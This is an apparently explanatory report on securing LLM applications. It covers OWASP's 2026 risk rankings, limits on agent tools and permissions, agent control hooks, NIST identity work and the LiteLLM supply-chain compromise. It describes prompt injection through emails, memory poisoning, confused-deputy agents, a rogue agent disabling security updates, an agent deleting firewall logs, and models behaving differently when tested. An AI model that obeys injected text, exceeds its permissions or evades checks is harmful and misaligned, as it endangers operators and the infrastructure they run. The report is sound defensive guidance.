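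A bigger problem for OWASP's explanation is that vulnerability databases also record flaws that nobody has exploited. Good defences reduce successful attacks, but a team that takes injection seriously may find and report more flaws, which would raise the count.

Under-reporting could produce the same low figure even if the defences were poor. Victims may mistake a successful injection for normal use. Someone who discovers an injection in a company's private chatbot may have nowhere public to record it, since vulnerability databases mostly cover products that many organisations use.

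Classification could matter just as much. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related software. They labelled a random sample of 100 by hand, using OWASP's 2025 categories and allowing more than one label per advisory. Prompt injection appeared in 18, behind only supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20).

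That is still well within the top ten. The researchers also found that the standard fields in an advisory don't record whether an LLM was involved. The fields identify the faulty code, such as a program that runs commands it should have rejected, but not the prompt that delivered those commands. Someone who reads the whole advisory can recognise a prompt injection that the official label omits.

Of the 18 advisories, ten also involved excessive agency and ten involved improper output handling, including seven that involved both, which leaves about five that involved neither. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one label, based on the final damage, most prompt injections could have ended up in other categories. The sample is small and covers only open-source software, so it can't establish what happened in OWASP's much larger collection. Still, prompt injection can evidently be a common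 flaw in one type of public database, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good defences keep it out of such databases.

Prompt injection may also cause less harm than practitioners think, because attackers have easier methods. The Drift thief needed only stolen tokens. The incident count can't show which explanation is right, and effective defences could be used to explain a low count for any risk. A better test would compare attempts with successes. Ten successful injections alongside 10,000 blocked ones would support OWASP's explanation, while ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest that the defences are weak and the attack is rare.

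Prompt injection still deserves to be ranked first for many applications, judging by what attackers could do. The incident data neither confirm nor refute that ranking.

### Why misinformation ranks higher in the data

Misinformation, by contrast, ranks near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. OWASP argues that many voters underestimate the risk, since tools and other programs now act on wrong answers. In another post, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io suggests that people whose work focuses on attackers overlook failures that don't involve an attacker.

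Both explanations make sense, but the choice of databases probably accounts for part of the gap. Shifat and colleagues found no cases of misinformation among their 100 advisories. When a chatbot gives a false answer, there is usually no faulty line of code for an advisory to describe. Most of the misinformation cases in OWASP's data therefore probably came from the database of AI harms, where people report chatbots' public errors.

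The ranking would then depend on how many records came from each source. Suppose 18% of vulnerability records involve prompt injection and none involve misinformation, while half of the harm records involve misinformation and none involve prompt injection. A collection of 800 vulnerability records and 200 harm records would contain 144 cases of prompt injection and 100 of misinformation, so prompt injection would rank first. With 200 vulnerability records and 800 harm records, there would be 36 cases of prompt injection and 400 of misinformation, so misinformation would rank first even though neither risk had changed.

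The data also have a reporting bias, because people can often see that an answer is false, whereas a successful injection may leave no obvious sign. The data therefore don't prove that misinformation does more damage, but they are a good reason to move it up from near the bottom. Seventh place looks too low for a system whose users act on its answers without checking them.

### Designing for a model that will be fooled

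Like NIST, OWASP assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. According to Invicti, the new edition's main advice is to design the rest of the system so that a successful attack does no serious damage. When the list began, Wilson says, the community wrongly thought developers could largely avoid prompt injection by being careful, as they can with SQL injection.

A filter's success rate can be misleading because attackers can keep trying. Suppose the utility's assistant receives 50 malicious emails in a year and a filter has a 98% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A filter that stops 99.5% would reduce this to about 22%, but the attacker could respond by sending more emails.

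Filters are still worth having, since they reduce the number of attacks that other safeguards must contain. Limiting what a successful attack could do helps more. If the ordering software won't stop a main pump until a supervisor approves, it doesn't matter how persuasive the email was. The software applies the rule the same way every time, which no LLM can guarantee.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but worries about how companies will apply it. An agent's behaviour differs from one run to the next, so reviewers can't approve all of it in advance. Maccherone would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt. That is sensible for a badly worded summary, which somebody can correct. But quick detection may still be too late for an action that could damage a pump or stop the water supply, so the utility needs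 the limit as well.

Some companies will use a second AI model to check the first. Mend.io warns that a checker from the same model family may share the first model's weaknesses. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. A fixed rule is a better check wherever the utility can write one.

Limiting what the system can do protects less against misinformation. If the assistant recommends the wrong bearing clearance and an engineer uses it, the engineer performs the harmful action and is authorized to do so, so the danger would remain even if the utility removed all of the assistant's tools. The utility has to check the answer or test the pump before returning it to service.

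### Re-ranking the list for one system

OWASP's order describes LLM applications in general. A team should start with all ten entries and name the feature of its own system that makes each one possible. If it can't find one, either the risk doesn't apply or the inventory is incomplete. For each entry that applies, the team then writes down who could trigger the failure, the worst likely result and any limit already in place. The invented utility might produce this order for its maintenance assistant:

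| Utility's rank | Risk (OWASP's rank) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection (1) | Anyone can email the assistant |
| 2 | Misinformation (7) | Engineers use its answers to repair pumps |
| 3 | Excessive Agency (3) | A false work order could send out a crew |
| 4 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | The document store contains plant diagrams |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning (5) | Contractors write notes that the assistant retrieves |
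| 6 | Supply Chain (4) | Two outside companies can change the product |
| 7 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9) | The builder keeps several utilities' documents in one index |
| 8 | Improper Output Handling (10) | Summaries appear on a web page that shows only plain text |
| 9 | Hidden Context Exposure (8) | The instructions contain no secrets, and other software enforces the rules |
| 10 | Unbounded Consumption (6) | Staff logins and spending caps limit the cost |

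The order depends on how the application is built and who can use it. If the builder gave each utility a separate index, vector weaknesses would fall to the bottom. For the public chatbot described earlier, unbounded consumption would be near the top, because anyone on the internet could run up the bill. Excessive agency would hardly matter if that chatbot had no tools.

The team should also look for risks that combine. In the study by Shifat and colleagues, 37 of the 100 advisories fell into more than one category. In several cases, an attacker's prompt shaped the model's output, the application failed to check that output, and a tool ran it as a command. Three people each working on one entry might all miss this path. A single fix can also lower several risks. If the work-order system accepts only valid part numbers and actions from a short list, it reduces the harm from prompt injection,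 excessive agency and improper output handling.

### What goes wrong when the list becomes a checklist

OWASP presents its lists as guidance, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline. A buyer may send suppliers a ten-question form and accept a ticked box as the answer to each question. Such a form leaves out nearly all the advice in the new edition, which is 122 pages long, up from 46.

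A tick can also hide whether a safeguard is effective. A supplier that runs a filter can honestly say it addresses prompt injection, even if the model behind the filter can delete every work order. The buyer would learn more by asking what the worst result would be if the filter failed.

Test reports can mislead in a similar way. A tester who only chats with the assistant can look for prompt injection but can't inspect the training data or find out where the model files came from. The report should therefore mark supply chain and poisoning risks as untested, or the buyer may assume the system passed.

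Reference numbers can cause mistakes because they change between editions. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If a contract requires a supplier to "address LLM06" without naming the edition, the supplier could install a spending cap when the buyer wanted tighter permissions. The list's mapping to nine frameworks, including NIST's guidance, can also mislead buyers, because a matching entry doesn't show that the supplier has followed the guidance.

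A supplier could also address all ten entries and still neglect ordinary security. Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding weakness in LLM software. Most of the advisories described familiar ones, such as programs that run untrusted commands or services that don't require a login. A buyer who asks only about AI risks may miss these weaknesses.

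## Limiting what AI agents can do

If a chatbot misreads a repair manual, the engineer may still catch the mistake, but an agent may already have ordered the wrong part. OWASP calls the underlying problem excessive agency and ranks it third in its 2026 list. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said in OWASP's announcement of the list that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

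### How a wrong output becomes a wrong action

A tool that opens work orders acts on a request whether it began with an engineer or with a sentence hidden in a supplier's email, because both kinds of request arrive in the same format. Memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, lets one bad input affect decisions weeks later. Delegated credentials, which the agent uses to act on somebody's behalf, make a bad request look legitimate to the system that receives it.

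The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates the danger of broad permissions with a fictional purchasing agent. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries a trusted identity. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them.

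OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition of the list, traces the problem to three causes:

- Excessive functionality means a tool can do more than the job needs. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also delete them, or may forget to disconnect a tool tried out during development.
- Excessive permissions means the tool's account has too many rights on other systems. A tool that only reads a database might log in with an account that can also change its records.
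- Excessive autonomy means the application takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

For an email summariser that can also send messages, OWASP suggests a remedy for each cause: a plugin that can only read, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". Any one of these would stop a malicious email from making the assistant forward private messages, but using more than one is safer because they fail for different reasons. An update may add sending to the plugin, an administrator may widen the login's permissions, and a busy user may press "send" without looking.

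These remedies limit the damage regardless of why the model went wrong, whether it misread something or was attacked.

### The ten risks on OWASP's agentic list

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers these failures in more detail. OWASP (2025) released it after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, and the expert reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. In a launch post, OWASP (2025) links entries to real incidents, which is evidence that the risks exist but not that OWASP ranked them correctly.

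In agent goal hijack (ASI01 in OWASP's numbering), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, often through text the agent reads. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is an example. In memory and context poisoning (ASI06), an attacker plants false information or instructions where the agent will find them later. For example, a contractor might write in a note that managers have approved a certain supplier for urgent repairs. If the invented utility's maintenance assistant saves this as a fact, it may keep recommending the supplier even after somebody deletes the note.

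Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) means that an agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. In another example from the joint guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account can write to the whole file system. A narrower tool would have protected them. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers confused deputies and stolen agent credentials. Besides limiting the agent's tools, the purchasing agent's owner needed to check who was behind each request.

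Unexpected code execution (ASI05) affects agents that write and run programs. An attacker who can influence the code may gain control of the computer that runs it. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) arise because some agents load tools or call on other agents while running, so a review before launch can't cover every component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that attackers can publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so attackers have a reason to write them.

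The remaining four entries describe failures that spread between agents or to the people who trust them. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) lets an attacker forge or alter messages between agents. In cascading failures (ASI08), one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. For example, an inventory agent might wrongly report that the utility is out of bearings, and a purchasing agent might then order 40.

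Rogue agents (ASI10) depart from their intended purpose, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) takes advantage of people's trust in agents. People may approve a harmful action because the agent recommends it confidently, so this risk can defeat human approval, the safeguard many companies rely on most.

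One attack can involve several entries. A malicious email might hijack the assistant's goal, misuse its ordering tool and leave an instruction in its memory. A team should use the list to question a design, without assigning each attack to a single entry. The utility can skip ASI07 while it has one agent, but must return to that entry if it divides the work between two agents.

### Reducing tools and permissions

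A team can work through seven limits in order, starting with those that make a harmful action impossible and ending with those that only reduce the damage. The order mostly follows OWASP's advice on excessive agency, with additions from NIST and the joint guidance.

The team should first remove every tool the agent doesn't need for its job, including any left over from development. Staff then have to do some tasks by hand, and a few may turn to unapproved AI tools instead. A month of logs from a trial helps the team decide which tools to keep, since it shows which ones staff used.

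Next, the team should narrow the tools that remain. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or opens any web address. If an agent only needs to save a file, the developer should build a tool that only saves files. The utility's ordering tool could accept a pump number, a fault from a fixed list and a part number, and reject everything else. Developers then have more small tools to maintain, and the agent can't handle cases that don't fit the form. These drawbacks are greatest for coding agents, which are useful largely because they can run arbitrary commands. A sandbox, an isolated environment with little to damage, suits them better.

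The agent also needs its own identity, with short-lived credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes people commonly giving agents a personal password or a permanent key that works for anyone who finds it. Companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A separate identity makes it clear in the logs which actions were the agent's, and lets the utility shut out one agent without locking out any staff.

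Short-lived credentials would have made the Drift theft harder. The attacker exported data over ten days with stolen tokens. If those tokens had expired after 15 minutes, the attacker would also have had to steal the means of getting new ones. NIST also points to proof of possession, which requires a program to prove that it holds a secret key before it can use a token. Short-lived credentials give the utility another service to keep running, because no agent can work if the system that issues tokens fails. Some older equipment accepts only a fixed password, so the utility would have to put a gateway in front of it.

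NIST adds that an agent with narrow permissions may still find a forgotten password and use it to gain more access. Limiting the agent therefore includes removing old credentials from every place it can read.

When the agent works for a particular person, it should have no more access than that person. If *A* is the set of actions the agent may take and *U* the set the user may take, the agent should have only the actions in both:

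permitted actions = *A* ∩ *U*

Suppose the assistant is allowed to read manuals, repair records and plant diagrams, while a junior engineer is allowed to read manuals, repair records and the staff rota. The engineer should be able to read only the manuals and repair records through the assistant. The document store has to check this on every request. In the joint guidance's example of a customer-support agent, the system keeps relying on permissions checked at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach customers' accounts.

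These checks require every connected system to recognise both the agent and the user, which many older systems can't do. Overnight jobs have no user, so they need narrow rights of their own. If an attacker hijacks the assistant while a senior manager is using it, the formula gives the attacker a good deal of access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), adds that an agent's combined answer may be more sensitive than any of the documents it draws on, even if the user has the right to read each one.

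The fifth limit separates reading untrusted content from acting, a design NIST's attack taxonomy also suggests. The joint guidance calls the two roles "Reader" and "Actuator". At the utility, the reader would also answer engineers' questions, while the actuator would only open work orders from a few fixed fields. The actuator may not need a model, since ordinary software can fill in a form. The drawback is that engineers can no longer tell one assistant to read a report and act on what it finds.

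### Approval, spending and speed

A person should approve any action that would be hard to undo. Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need this approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into treating an action as too minor to need approval.

NIST warns that if agents need approval for everything, the constant requests will cause "consent fatigue", where users click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. NIST offers no measurements for agents, but the comparison is a good one because in both cases people learn that approving the request ends the interruption.

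Approving every work order is unrealistic because of the workload alone. If the assistant opens 40 work orders a day and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each, the checks take 80 minutes. If only three orders a day would stop equipment or cost more than $500, checking just those takes six minutes. Suppose the supervisor catches nine in ten dangerous orders when reading three a day, but only two in ten when clicking through 40. Requiring approval less often then protects better against dangerous orders, although the utility has to accept that some minor false orders will go through unread.

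The approval screen should show the exact request the tool will carry out. If it shows the agent's own summary, a hijacked agent could describe a pump shutdown as a routine inspection. Some AI companies are developing "flight plans", in which the user approves a list of actions once, before work begins. This reduces interruptions, but it protects the user only if separate software blocks any action outside the plan.

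The last step is to cap spending and speed. OWASP is careful to say that rate limits don't prevent excessive agency. They limit how much harm an agent can do before somebody notices:

number of harmful actions ≤ maximum rate × time until someone stops the agent

If staff take three hours to notice false work orders, an agent that can open one every second could open 10,800. With a cap of ten an hour, it could open 30. But the cap would also delay legitimate orders after a storm that damages 60 pumps, so staff need a way to raise it that the agent can't use. A cap can't prevent a single disastrous action, so the utility still needs the approval rule.

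### The utility's assistant before and after

The table applies these limits to the utility's earlier, more ambitious plan, which gave the assistant four tools. The "before" column assumes that the firm building the assistant always chose the most convenient setting.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Open work orders, reserve parts, send email, change the maintenance schedule | Open work orders, reserve parts |
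| Work-order access | Create, edit and delete any order | Create orders from fixed fields |
| Document access | Every document, whoever asks | Only documents that the engineer asking may open |
| Emails and contractors' notes | Read by the model that has the tools | Read by a separate model without tools |
| Login | One permanent key for all systems | Separate agent identities, with tokens that expire after 15 minutes |
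| Memory | Anything from any conversation, indefinitely | No text from outsiders, and entries expire after 30 days |
| Approval | None | Supervisor approves orders that stop equipment or cost over $500 |
| Caps | None | Ten orders an hour and $2,000 of parts a day |

An email might tell the assistant to send the plant diagrams to a stranger and open an order to stop a main pump. In the first design, the assistant could do both within seconds. In the second, the model that reads the email can't send messages or open orders. At worst, it could pass on a false quantity or part number, and the spending cap would limit the loss. These limits hold whether attackers fool the model in 1% of attempts or in half of them.

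The second design leaves some risks. A dishonest contractor could still invent a repair history that leads an engineer to order the wrong work, and a supervisor could approve a bad order. The assistant is also less helpful, since engineers have to email suppliers and change the schedule themselves. In an emergency at 2 a.m., an engineer shouldn't have to wait for permission to use the assistant's ordering tool and can instead open the order directly in the work-order system, under the utility's usual rules for staff.

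### What the joint government guidance adds

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on May 1. Much of it supports the limits above, but it is stricter about where to use agents. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and say organisations should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing. For example, if nobody reads a weekly report, the utility should cancel it instead of building an agent to write it.

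This advice would rule out part of the utility's plan. Reserving a gasket is low-risk, but plant diagrams are sensitive, so the utility should not give the assistant access to them, even when the engineer using it is allowed to open them directly. Many organisations will probably not be this strict. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. Their caution is still justified where a mistake could damage equipment or endanger people, because logs and rollbacks cannot undo physical harm.

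The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. OWASP's list gives less attention to accountability. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the account and a third sends the money, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused an error. The agencies recommend a single set of logs for all exchanges between agents. Agents should not be able to change the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Keeping such logs is expensive because agents produce a lot of repetitive text, and important events are easy to miss in it.

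They also recommend "graduated autonomy". An organisation starts an agent with little access, gives it more as it proves reliable, and takes access away after failures. Reliability is hard to judge, however. The same guidance acknowledges that tests of agents are immature, that small changes in wording can alter the results, and that models may behave differently when they are being tested. Passing a test is therefore weak grounds for giving an agent more access. The utility would learn more from several months in which the assistant only proposed work orders and engineers recorded every one they had to correct, though that record would be little evidence of how the assistant would behave under a determined attack.

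For moderately important actions, the agencies suggest having several AI agents approve each other's decisions, though this works less well if the agents use the same model and so share its weaknesses. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also suggest human approval.

The guidance lists dozens of unranked recommendations, from basic access limits to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. A small utility can't follow them all, but it could begin with the appendix, which lists ordinary precautions to take before introducing agents, such as least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested incident response plan.

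### The Agent Control Standard

Each agent product currently implements such limits in its own way. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which its developers donated to OWASP in 2026, is meant to provide a common method. It describes rules that a company can reuse across agent frameworks and enforce while the agent runs.

The main mechanism is a hook, a point at which the software running the agent pauses for a decision. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) explains that hooks cover the whole life of an agent, including user messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and starting another agent. At each hook, the software sends details such as the tool, the requested action and the agent's identity to a separate checker, called a Guardian Agent. The checker can permit, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask about it.

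If the utility's assistant tried to reserve 500 gaskets, for instance, the checker could deny the request or reduce it to ten before it reached the parts system. Of the standard's two other components, one records agents' actions in formats that existing monitoring tools can read, and the other keeps a current list of each agent's models, tools and data sources.

The standard provides a place to apply rules, but the utility still has to write them and decide what happens when the checker fails. Blocking every action would stop the assistant, while allowing every action would remove the protection when an attacker might want it gone. For a simple limit such as a maximum quantity, the checker should apply a fixed rule rather than use an LLM.

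The standard is also very new, as its developers published version 0.1.0 on May 27, 2026. According to a copy of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) roadmap on GitHub, version 1 includes a sample checker, but only version 3 adds the ability to deny or modify actions through two widely used protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. A product that "supports ACS" might therefore only record what its agents do, so a buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate a blocked action.

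The buyer should also ask which ACS the vendor means, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. Microsoft's version defines eight points at which to check an agent and a different set of decisions (allow, warn, deny or escalate).

According to the Agent Control Standard's launch announcement, no single company owns or controls it. But Bargury of Zenity co-created it, and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor that also sells agent security. Both would benefit if companies decide they need such checks. OWASP's involvement may make the standard more neutral, and an open format should at least make it easier for customers to change vendors.

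### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST has been asking many of the same questions but has not yet published instructions. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In February, the NIST centre that builds working examples of security technology published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposes a project to show companies how to identify agents, control their access and trace their actions.

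The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk in November. The listing still described the project as planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, and NIST now accepts feedback continuously. NIST has not yet published a project description. The project is supposed to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products.

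Booth and colleagues plan to build on existing standards where they can. OAuth 2.0, the standard for tokens like those Drift held, can limit what a program may do in another system. MCP already relies on OAuth to grant access. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, so the utility's parts system could confirm that a request came from the assistant. SCIM helps administrators create and revoke accounts across many systems, which matters when a company has to shut down an agent quickly.

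The project would start with agents inside a company, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. For example, the first practice guide would not cover a supplier's sales agent that contacts the utility's purchasing system.

The paper's hardest question is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Conventional access control assumes that an administrator knows the job in advance. The utility can avoid most of this problem because its assistant has only two tools, but a general-purpose agent that plans its own work is harder to limit. Its owner could grant access separately for each task, but then a person or program has to judge every request, which again risks consent fatigue or a checker that attackers can fool.

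Better identity standards also can't determine whether a permitted action is sensible. A perfect identity system would have recorded which agent posted each screenshot on GitHub, but it would have stopped the agents only if somebody had also written a rule against publishing confidential material.

The utility can use the existing standards before NIST publishes its guide. It can require the firm that builds its assistant to give each agent a separate identity, issue tokens that expire within an hour, and provide a way to revoke one agent's access while the others keep working. The utility should then test revocation, because a contract clause won't help if nobody knows how to shut the agent out.

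## Vetting models, data and suppliers

Limits on an agent give little protection if the software that enforces them contains malicious code. Few companies build an AI product from scratch. The firm behind the invented utility's maintenance assistant started with another company's model and added free code written by strangers. An attacker could tamper with any of these parts:

| Part | At the utility | How an attacker could tamper with it |
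|---|---|---|
| Base model | The LLM behind the assistant | Poison its training data or replace the weights file |
| Fine-tuning data | Old work orders | File false ones |
| Adapter | A small file that teaches the model the utility's vocabulary | Publish a malicious one under a trusted name |
| Code libraries | Free packages inside both AI products | Publish a malicious update with a stolen login |
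| Connectors | Programs that link the assistant to email and work orders | Steal their tokens or alter what they do |
| Hosting | The clouds that run both models | Read the data or swap the model |

The utility has contracts with only a few of the companies involved, and the authors of the free packages may not know it exists.

### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores the steps for rebuilding a saved object. A program that loads the file carries out those steps, and an attacker can add one that steals passwords. Formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading the file doesn't run an attacker's code.

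Poisoned weights can make the pump model miss a failing bearing, but they do harm only through the model's output, where a separate alarm may catch the mistake. Code hidden in a model file runs when a program loads the file, before the model produces any output, and it has all of that program's permissions. On the pump vendor's server, the code might be able to read every customer's data.

A model saved in a safe format can still contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the model's weights, which any format can store. Some models also come with separate code files, which the loading software will run if a developer allows it. Converting a pickle file to a safe format protects later users, but somebody usually has to load the original first, and should do so on an isolated computer.

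### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to more than 100 LLMs. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in one developer's tool, uses it to steal other developers' credentials, and then poisons their tools too.

The attack began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. A Trivy credential had leaked earlier, and Cyber Daily reports that Trivy's owners replaced it without completely revoking the old one. LiteLLM's automated build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, so it installed a malicious one. The attackers could then publish their own versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

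PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) together give this timeline for March:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Attackers compromise Trivy |
| March 24, 10:39 UTC | Malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appear on PyPI |
| 1 hour 19 minutes after upload | PyPI receives the first report |
| 2 hours 32 minutes after upload | PyPI quarantines the package |
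| March 27 | Attackers publish malicious versions of another package, Telnyx |
| March 30 | LiteLLM releases a clean version from a rebuilt system |

PyPI's longer figure for the exposure fits the download count better than LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installs across all versions.

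The malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program used the affected part of LiteLLM. Corgea (2026), a security company, explains that version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Public warnings were also unreliable. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, recounts in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

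The number of victims is uncertain. In August, the security company CloudSEK linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 "pipelines", the automated systems that build and release software. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) explains that CloudSEK worked from roughly 434,000 files the attackers had captured, and that its totals are not victim counts. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* cites another firm as saying that most of these organisations were affected earlier, probably through Trivy. The 119,000 downloads are not a victim count either, because one company's build system can download the same package many times.

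Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A malicious code library had put training data, another part of the AI supply chain, at risk. Australian police arrested two suspected members of TeamPCP on August 26.

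WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026) tells water utilities that the campaign matters even if they develop no software, because their vendors' tools connect to sensitive systems. The invented utility would need to ask the firm that built its assistant whether the firm had installed either version.

### Checking a model or package before use

LiteLLM users were unaffected if they used the company's hosted service or ran its official ready-made image, which specified exact versions of the packages it needed. Specifying exact versions is one of seven steps a team can take before accepting a model or package.

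The first is to record who made the item, where the team downloaded it and what it was built from. The record can expose an impostor's copy and help the team find affected systems later. It does not protect the team when attackers take over a trusted developer's account.

Next, the team should verify hashes and signatures. A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash, but not that the file was ever safe. The team should get the hash from a different place than the file, since an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can probably also replace a hash posted there. A signature proves that somebody used the developer's signing key, but not that it was the developer. Trend Micro describes an attack on another package, elementary-data, in which a single GitHub comment made the project's own system build and sign a malicious release that passed every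 standard PyPI check.

The third step is to choose a file format that can't run code. This removes one route of attack but doesn't protect against backdoors or malicious libraries.

The team should then scan the files. Scanners find known malware and calls to functions that attackers often abuse, but they can miss new malware and can't predict a model's behavior from its weights. The team should also vet the scanner, as the Trivy case showed, and run it without access to passwords or the credentials used to publish software.

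Fifth, the team should test the item on an isolated computer with fake credentials and watch for unexpected connections. This would probably have exposed LiteLLM 1.82.8, which tried to send data out as soon as Python started. The test is less useful against code that waits a month before acting. For the pump model, the team should also replay readings from past failures, though a model with a backdoor could still pass.

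The sixth step is to pin the version, so that new code arrives only when somebody decides to install it. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version automatically. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package. Teams can also set a "cooldown", a minimum age for new releases. PyPI gives three days as an example, while the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests seven. Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so these need a faster route.

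Finally, the team should plan how to withdraw the item. It should keep the last good version, list every credential the item can read and know how staff will work without it. Deleting a malicious package doesn't recover the keys it has already sent out, and the FBI warns that criminals may use them long afterwards. The team must therefore replace those keys and confirm that the old ones no longer work, which Trivy's owners failed to do.

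### What SP 800-218A asks of each party

NIST covers much of this in SP 800-218A, which Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) titled *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It adds AI material to SP 800-218, NIST's general framework for secure software development, and readers need both. It addresses companies that produce models, companies that build systems around them, and buyers. Because the three may share a task, Booth and colleagues suggest that they agree in writing who does what and how each will show that it has done its part. For the utility's assistant, a sensible division would be:

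| Party | Main tasks, with NIST's suggested priority |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Restrict access to the weights (high), check training data for poisoning (high), supply hashes or signatures (medium) |
| Firm that built the assistant | Verify, scan and test every acquired model and component before use (high), retest after retraining or when adding a data source (high) |
| Utility | Tell suppliers its security requirements (medium), decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (high) |

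NIST gives low priority to the task that covers safe file formats and only asks developers to "consider" them. That priority is too low for anyone who downloads models from strangers, because choosing a safe format takes little effort and removes a serious danger.

SP 800-218A applies to generative AI and very large, general-purpose models, so it doesn't formally cover the pump model, although most of the tasks above would suit that model. SP 800-218A also leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems. The general framework is under revision, and a draft that NIST released in December 2025 adds a practice for making software updates reliable. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes matching SP 800-218A to the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, but as of January 2026 this work was still "resources pending".

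### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, and an SBOM for AI also describes models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on the minimum an SBOM for AI should contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidelines group this content into seven clusters. The guidelines are voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes, so a buyer who wants an SBOM for AI has to ask for it.

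Agencies from several countries also updated the minimum contents of ordinary SBOMs in July. One of them, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC (2026)), advises starting with those and adding fields where AI needs them. A short list for the pump model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
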